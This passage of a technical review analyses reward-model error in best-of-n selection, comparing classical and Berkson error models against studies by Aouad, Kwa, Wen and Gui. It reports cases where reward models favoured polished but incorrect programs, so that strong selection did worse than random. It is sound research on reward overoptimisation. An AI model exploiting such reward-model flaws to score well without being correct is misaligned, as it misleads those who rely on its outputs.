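Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each reward model on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts. The highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation.

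Before plotting score and gold reward, Aouad and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation. This makes the curves easy to compare but removes the information needed to identify the error model. In the earlier matched example, the classical and Berkson reward models both had a correlation of 0.71 with true value. After rescaling, both would show a gain of 2.34 in score and 1.66 in gold reward for best-of-64. A gap between the curves therefore shows only that the correlation is less than perfect.

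The theory behind the experiment assumes mean-independent Berkson error. To show how much a given number of comparisons can achieve, Aouad and colleagues construct a score equal to the expected gold reward given those comparisons, which has this kind of error by definition. But the good fit is not evidence that the trained reward models have this kind of error, because any score that ranks responses in the same order would give best-of-n the same gold reward.

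### Tails and accuracy

Another approach is to look only at the scores, which requires no gold reward. Kwa and colleagues used it to judge whether heavy-tailed errors are likely in practice. They examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to text from a Llama chat model, which were approximately normal, and the scores that two reward models gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens.

The scores from the smaller model (1.4 billion parameters) again looked normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text result because a language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

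Light-tailed scores are compatible with both error models, and the ranking of responses doesn't determine how heavy the tail is. If a designer replaces normally distributed scores U with e^U, the new scores are heavy-tailed, but best-of-n selects the same responses.

The most common way to evaluate a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of selection and training. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of models.

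For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the improvement in gold reward from optimising the other model's score by the improvement from optimising the gold reward itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. With one choice of gold model, the gold reward hardly fell under strong selection, while with another it fell for nearly every reward model.

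Wen and colleagues compared these results with what independent normal noise would imply, using a formula they could only solve numerically. It has a simple closed form. If score and true value have a correlation of ρ, the accuracy on random pairs is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For example, a correlation of 0.71 gives an accuracy of 75%. The correlation also determines what fraction of a perfect reward model's improvement best-of-n achieves, so accuracy would determine that fraction exactly if all variables were normal.

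The same is true for normal Berkson error, because the formula depends only on the correlation. Accuracy can't distinguish the two models, but reward models that clearly depart from the predicted relation are evidence against the normal form of both. Wen and colleagues found such outliers under best-of-n.

Their design is less suited to testing pure classical or Berkson error, because the gold model in each pair is a trained reward model with training noise that the other model doesn't fully share. Even in the simplest case, the differences between the two reward models would follow the mixed error model.

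In the same study, calibration error barely predicted how well selection worked, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n. This would be expected if calibration error mostly reflects the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the shape of m(u), because they compared reward model scores with checked correctness instead of with another reward model's scores. They used a public benchmark from 2024 that covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts, each with 32 responses from one of four language models. The 13 reward models ranged from 1.8 billion to 340 billion parameters.

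In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six failures were on programming, and the table gives their details.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
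| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |

Picking the program that Starling 7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking one at random. The losses for Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron are too large to be plausibly explained by sampling noise. Since independent error can't make selection worse than random, these three reward models have neither Berkson nor classical error on this task, whatever the tails of the distributions.

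Four of the six reward models had accuracy below 50%, which points to the same conclusion. They preferred incorrect programs more often than not, so the problem wasn't confined to the highest scores.

Eurus 7B is closer to the pattern heavy-tailed noise would produce. Its accuracy was above 50%. The programs it selected were correct most often at n = 2, and 5.9 points less often at n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). This fall rules out Berkson error and normal or Laplace classical error. It is uncertain whether its top-scoring responses were really worse than average, because the difference was small and disappeared when Gui and colleagues looked at the top eight responses instead of the top four.

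Starling 7B's scores for Llama text looked normal to Kwa and colleagues and did not reveal the model's failure on programs.

More generally, Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores did not help predict where limiting n would improve results. It scored 0.36 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The correctness of the top four responses scored 0.98, and ordinary accuracy scored 0.97. Only 9 of the 130 test cases clearly benefited from limiting n, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.97 means little.

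### Polished but incorrect programs

The incorrect programs with top scores looked better than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them parsed, defined the required function and came with a prose explanation. They were less likely to include examples or tests. Overall, these differences are consistent with a bias towards polish, but Gui and colleagues didn't edit the programs to see whether these features changed the scores.

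The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With Eurus 7B, the top four programs were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The difference changed sign between language models for the other five reward models too. A designer therefore can't test a reward model on one policy's responses and assume that the result holds for another's.

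A second experiment used newer reward models and more responses. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear fall in correctness at large n on either problem set.

They then removed the question. On the harder problem set, the answers selected by one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, were now correct most often at n = 4 and 6.0 points less often at n = 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than average. When they instead replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", which kept the usual conversation format, the top 1% were correct 4.9 points more often than average. The missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the unfamiliar format may have contributed.

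### Why the successful cases don't settle it

The 59 successful combinations don't favour either error model, because a rising m(u) is compatible with both. The test uses only the order of the scores and whether each response is correct, so it provides no information about the scale.

Suppose 30% of answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for incorrect answers and 1 for correct ones. The error is classical because each score is the true value plus independent noise. But a designer can replace each score with the probability that the answer is correct given that score.

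| Original score | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 84% |

The new scores have mean-independent Berkson error and rank all answers in the same order as the original scores, so Gui and colleagues would get identical results from either set.

A designer can also rescale the scores to make the error classical. Suppose correct answers are more likely than incorrect ones to pass every threshold, and the scores of both groups spread continuously over the same range. The designer can then always stretch the scale so that each percentile of the correct answers' scores, such as the median, is exactly one unit above the same percentile of the incorrect answers' scores. The two groups then have the same distribution, shifted by one unit, which is classical error.

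Fixing the scale in advance would make correctness labels more informative. If the designer allows only changes of unit and zero point, classical error requires the scores of correct and incorrect answers to have distributions of the same shape and spread. The designer can check this by plotting the two distributions side by side for each question.
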